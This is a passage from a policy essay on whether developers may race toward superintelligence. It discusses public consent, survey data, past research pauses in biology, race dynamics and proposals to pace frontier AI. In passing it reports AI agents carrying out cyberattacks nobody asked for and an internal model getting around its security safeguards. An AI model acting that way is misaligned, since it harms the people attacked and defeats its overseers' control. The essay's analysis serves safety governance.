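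They could also compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, though after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualists cannot explain why the victims of risky practices deserve compensation. On their view, if the risk was fair when society took it, the people it harms seem to have no complaint. This is another reason to doubt that good odds alone can justify a risk.

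People commonly bear risks that others control. Saeri and colleagues give the example of airline passengers, who depend on engineers and regulators. Passengers accept this partly because regulators can ground an aircraft and courts can punish negligence. Saeri and colleagues add that many existing risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action to reduce it. The experts estimated that five of the 24 AI risks would exceed that level even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

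### What surveys have found

The most detailed American survey on the question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that its supporters expect enormous benefits while its critics warn of extreme risks. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), stresses that only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

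Two surveys, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), had similar results.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September to October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
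| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe? | 66% standards; 21% ban |

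The 82% figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with a statement when they see no alternative. The choice between standards and a ban is more informative. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Many Americans therefore seem to object to unregulated development more than to AI itself. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives has also risen, from 44% to 55% in a year (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

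The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35, even though old people have the most to gain from faster AI progress. They may be thinking of their grandchildren, or they may not expect AI to lengthen their lives. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Ipsos (2026) found that across 32 countries people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited (56%).

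Whether better-informed people are more cautious depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz included AI's ability to deceive people, so anyone who had read about the dangers had an advantage. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

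In the same survey, 58% called ending "disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called extinction a good reason not to. Respondents rated the two reasons separately, so we can't tell from their answers how much risk they would accept for a longer life, which anyone claiming their consent would most need to know. They would rather have international scientific organisations and national regulators decide than the companies. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed another 2,000 American adults and also found very strong support for monitoring powerful AI.

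### People who never agreed to wait

Defenders of speed can also appeal to consent. If AI could save many of the people who will otherwise die in the next ten years, a ten-year ban would lead to a great many deaths among people who never agreed to wait. If developers need the world's permission to launch superintelligence, it seems that governments should also need it to forbid the launch.

A common answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. But a government that bans a cure does more than fail to save people. It resembles someone who holds back a rescuer, and it needs a good reason.

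A better answer is that rescuers may impose only limited risks on bystanders. An ambulance may break the speed limit to help a patient, although this slightly endangers pedestrians. Public authorities set the rules, and any pedestrian may need an ambulance one day, so the practice fits Hansson's idea of an equitable system. No authority would let an ambulance take a 1% risk of killing the whole town. Similarly, a dying patient may be free to try an unproven drug, but not one that could kill the neighbours.

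Doctors operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die without help, but people can say whether they accept the risk of superintelligence, and there is still time to ask them. Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so governments could consult the public while researchers work, without delaying any cures. The consultation would come too late only if the research itself became dangerous before anyone was ready to launch.

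Governments have an advantage over companies in that voters can replace them and reverse a ban. But an elected government has authority only over its own country, and its decision to allow or forbid superintelligence would affect people everywhere. The roughly 96% of people who are not American, for example, have no vote on the American government's decision.

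## Can research be restrained, and does it matter if others go ahead?

An American ban on superintelligence would not bind a laboratory in China, and a company that stops work leaves its competitors free to carry on. Premise 5 is that refraining would not lead to a better outcome, given what others would then do. Biologists have held back dangerous research several times, so there is some evidence of what restraint can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

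### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, working at the request of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter that had no legal force but asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

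The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

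The full pause lasted about seven months, though some work waited longer for the new rules. It probably did little to delay medical progress. Researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. Scientists who published their work seem to have kept to the pause. The Soviet Union, however, was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme in the same years and later used the new genetic methods in it. The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately kept weapons off the agenda.

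Berg's colleagues were a small academic community that depended on a few public funders and had almost nothing to sell, whereas frontier AI companies fund their own research and compete for customers. The companies also have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which made an escape much less dangerous. AI should be easier to restrain in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, while gene splicing needed only an ordinary laboratory.

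### American rules on dangerous viruses

The dispute over airborne H5N1 flu led to two pauses in research. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in work on making the virus more transmissible. The pause ended up lasting a year. In 2014, the US government went further. It withheld new funding from experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop too.

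The official pause halted 21 projects, but over the next three years NIH let ten of them resume. Some of the halted work had an obvious medical purpose. For example, researchers wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice so they could test treatments on them. How much useful research the pause held up therefore depended heavily on which projects officials decided it covered, and they revised those decisions as they went along.

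The rules held for the projects they covered, but they left gaps because they worked through federal grants. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH said it should have been told beforehand. The university answered that it did not need NIH's clearance, since federal grants had not directly paid for the experiments. A laboratory with private or foreign funding had even less reason to seek clearance.

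Withdrawing grants would hardly affect AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers. A government that wanted to restrain them would have to regulate training or the computing power it needs.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 authors warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria. They asked researchers not to make such organisms, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. They did not object to mirror molecules by themselves, some of which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Not making mirror bacteria would mainly mean losing a possible way to manufacture those molecules cheaply and a way to study how life began.

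Nobody is known to have defied the call, but it has not yet been seriously tested. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has had to give up something within reach, and no company depends on selling them. Superintelligence does not exist yet either, but the steps towards it are profitable, and each new model is useful long before anyone builds a dangerous one.

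These cases show that people can sometimes restrain research, but they are weaker evidence that companies will abandon a technology worth trillions of dollars while their rivals are a few months behind.

### "Refraining changes nothing"

People who say "if we don't build it, someone else will" may mean that holding back changes nothing, that a careful developer improves the outcome, or that a rival's victory would be worse. These claims need different evidence, and a person can reject one and accept the others.

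Declining to build an AI system makes no difference only if someone else would build the same system at about the same time and with the same risk. This is nearly true for a single engineer in a company of thousands. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, and the first bomb still exploded the next summer.

This is less true of a leading company. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the leader stopped, a competitor might therefore reach the same point a few months later. If every American company stopped, the delay might be up to a year. The delay could be longer still, because the leader also pushes its rivals to move faster.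 Safety researchers could make use of even a few months.

The claim that others will go ahead anyway also undermines the argument from benefits. If others would build the same system, they would also find the same cures. A company that denies responsibility for the risks on these grounds therefore cannot justify its work by the lives it will save.

### "A careful developer improves the outcome"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

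Employees of a safety-minded AI company are in a similar position, with the difference that their presence may change the race. A new competitor can make everyone hurry. Suppose that a careful company has an even chance of getting to superintelligence first, and that its system would be half as dangerous as a rival's. If nobody hurried, its presence would multiply the overall risk by

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

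If the extra competition makes every system more dangerous by a factor *m*, the careful company does good only when 0.75*m* is less than 1, which means *m* must be below about 1.33. On these invented figures, a company that halves the danger of its own system still does more harm than good if the competition it adds raises the danger of every system by more than a third.

Amodei thinks that Anthropic can also make its rivals safer, a process he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes a tension,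 because the method works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He likes that rivals join the race to the top but considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad exchange. The effect on rivals is plausible, and there is some evidence for it besides Amodei's account. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Nobody has measured whether this improvement outweighs the added speed.

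A careful developer may also hope to build a lead and use the extra time to work on safety. This is the pause before deployment in Bostrom's model. CA23 estimates that the lead will be less than a month, compared with Bostrom's estimate of a few months.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2026), says he doesn't know what is right in such dire circumstances. But he is confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must do everything possible to change those circumstances. A company that says it is racing only because it has to should therefore be among the loudest supporters of an agreement to stop racing.

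### "A rival's victory would be worse"

In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI so that authoritarian regimes do not. Others make the same argument about a careless competitor in their own country. The argument is serious, since a government that controlled superintelligence might become impossible to remove.

For the argument to justify racing, a rival must be likely to build the system, racing must make the rival's victory less likely, and that victory must be bad enough to outweigh the extra danger of an accident. Suppose that racing gives a democracy an 80% chance of building the system first but carries a 20% risk of extinction, while going slower gives it a 50% chance but cuts the risk to 10%. If a good future led by a democracy is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future led by the rival is worth *v*, then racing is worth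 0.8 × (80 + 0.2*v*) and going slower is worth 0.9 × (50 + 0.5*v*). The two are equal when *v* is about 66, so racing is better only for people who think that the rival's victory would destroy more than about a third of the future's value.

Someone who fears permanent tyranny could well think so. But extinction would be just as bad whoever caused it, so the argument gets weaker as the risk of losing control rises. A democracy can also protect its lead by slowing its rival down. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, and American companies could spend any time this gains on safety.

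The rival may also be further behind than it seems. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared a German bomb. Rotblat left when he learned that the Germans had no serious prospect of building one, but the project continued.

### When everyone reasons this way

Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that anyone can use these arguments. He sums up the reasoning as the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. Each company and country can say this sincerely, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each gives as its excuse. Buterin would judge a plan by what would happen if everyone followed it. Diplomats call the problem the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive step as a threat. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a critic who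 thinks Amodei overlooks this dilemma and, by stressing hostility towards China, makes a dangerous arms race more likely.

The table gives one developer's score for each combination of choices, and its rival's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 if winning is safe, 2 if it is not | 1 |

If winning alone scores 4, the developer does better by racing whatever the rival does. Both then race and score 1, although both could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it usually takes enforcement to escape one. But if the winner would probably lose control of its own system, winning alone scores only 2, and holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back. With *p* as the chance that the rival holds back, a developer should do the same when

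3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above one half. It then needs good evidence of what the rival is doing more than it needs punishments. People who take loss of control seriously should therefore be more hopeful about an agreement than people who see superintelligence as a prize.

Buterin was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised the policy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness ("SURA"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but that he thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, Alexander thinks, humanity's chances would depend a good deal on careful companies being ahead. If those companies and their best employees had already left the field, he argues, only the careless ones would remain. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's best point, but expects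 that reasonable forms of stopping would more likely help than hurt even without a global pause.

Alexander also compared unilateral stopping to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one nuclear power to disarm alone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes these comparisons and offers others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. This example fits better than Ukraine in one way, because a careful AI company might cause the very disaster it fears, whereas Ukraine's weapons do not endanger everyone on Earth. But the example includes a government that could arrest both groups, and no authority has that kind of power over the United States and China.

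Much of this argument assumes that a company must either race or leave for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course, in which a company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody else followed. It would lose some time but keep its researchers and its income. The hard part, as Irving says, is judging whether others have responded, because the evidence would be ambiguous and companies rarely act on such evidence. Even so, the plan answers most of Alexander's worry, because the company could rejoin the race.

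### From racing to pacing

Company leaders themselves began to ask for restraint in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in AI's capabilities for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

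Amodei would not halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

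Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call for an AI slowdown within hours (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Two days later, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump regards AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. Congress was divided and took no action.

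On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, noting that the accord encouraged steps like the embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

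Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, repeats that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives as reasons that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He then outlines a law for frontier companies with five elements:

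- Risk assessments, which Parekh says would apply whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Mandatory testing, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators in every frontier company.
- A waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones, set at perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with.
- Thresholds of capability that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

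The waiting period is the most original part. It limits what a company does with a model in private, where rules about release have no effect. It is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

### What the companies have done

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh says more than 100 people are moving from other work to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

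Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that could rise over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

These steps are larger than anything the companies had done before, but the industry is also moving much faster. ABC News reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that lost six whole weeks in a year would still do

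46 × 2 = 92 weeks

of work at the old rate, against 52 the year before. Anthropic will lose less than that, because only one stage of training is waiting. The delay offsets a small part of the acceleration that Amodei gives as his reason for pacing.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-run cost, and investors may have expected the delay to be short. But the rise is still evidence against the idea that a company's owners will always punish it for caution.

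### Critics who find pacing too weak

After the September essay, Häggström compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. Having read the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changes the 50 to 85. Suppose that six more generations of models separate today's systems from one that nobody can stop. Fourteen days for each generation would gain

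6 × 14 = 84 days.

By the same arithmetic, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would gain roughly 12 to 18 months. That is at the lower end of the year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk, while Anthropic's voluntary version is several times too short to gain that much time. The calculation generously assumes that no useful capability work happens during the wait, though people could carry on with older models.

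Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. That follows if a company's own system is the main danger. But Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks "very small" and that less careful rivals are a large part of the danger, so he has reason to hold back only as far as he can without losing the lead.

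Much therefore depends on whether careful work can make the risks small. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because people's choices change the odds. He is right, but even the best choices may leave a large risk, just as some operations remain very dangerous even when the best surgeons perform them. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it.

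Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks why the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast it goes. The biologists at Asilomar also wrote rules for themselves, and people criticised them for it at the time. They had much less money at stake, though, and a public funder soon took over the rules. Amodei answers by asking for a law, and he would let American states go further than the federal government. Until Congress passes one, each company decides its own pace.

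### A pause that never ends

Other critics worry that a slowdown could go too far. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that a pause on AI might last for decades, and that enforcing it could require a dangerously powerful world authority. Bostrom said the same year that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. Permanently giving up most of what AI could offer might count as an existential catastrophe, since the term is not limited to extinction.

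Temporary restraints have sometimes lasted by accident. In 1975 the US government decided to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only if an ethics board approved it. The board reported in 1979 that such research could be acceptable. Its charter ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed it, so no project could get approval until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Private clinics went ahead without federal money, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. The episode supports both the fear that a restraint will persist because nobody is responsible for ending it and the fear that research will continue where the restraint doesn't apply.

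The danger of permanence can be set against the safety gained. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, but might never end. If never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below

1 − 0.80/0.88 ≈ 9%.

But people would still be alive and could lead good lives. If a future without superintelligence is worth half as much as a good future with it, the limit rises to about 21%.

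Calling a pause "permanent" is also an overstatement, since any later government can undo it. If a pause has a 5% chance of ending each year, it will probably end within 14 years and has only about an 8% chance of lasting 50. Later generations would lose little from such a pause, but today's old people would lose a great deal, and they have the best reason to fear one that drags on.

Some supporters of a pause have the opposite worry, that it could eventually speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a pause that the United States and China would enforce by being able to destroy each other's data centres. It argues that the pause would hold only while both governments remained convinced that a rapid advance was too dangerous, which could change with a new president or a shift in public opinion. If chips had piled up in the meantime, a sudden end to the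 pause could set off faster progress than before.

A government can guard against both dangers by deciding in advance what would end the pause and who would judge whether that condition had been met. The biologists of 1974 stopped work until they could meet and agree on precautions, then resumed. Amodei's waiting period would end automatically unless an agency extended it, so it is less likely than a general ban to last through neglect. But if the agency could extend it without limit, 90 days might still become many years. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension and the evidence that would end it.
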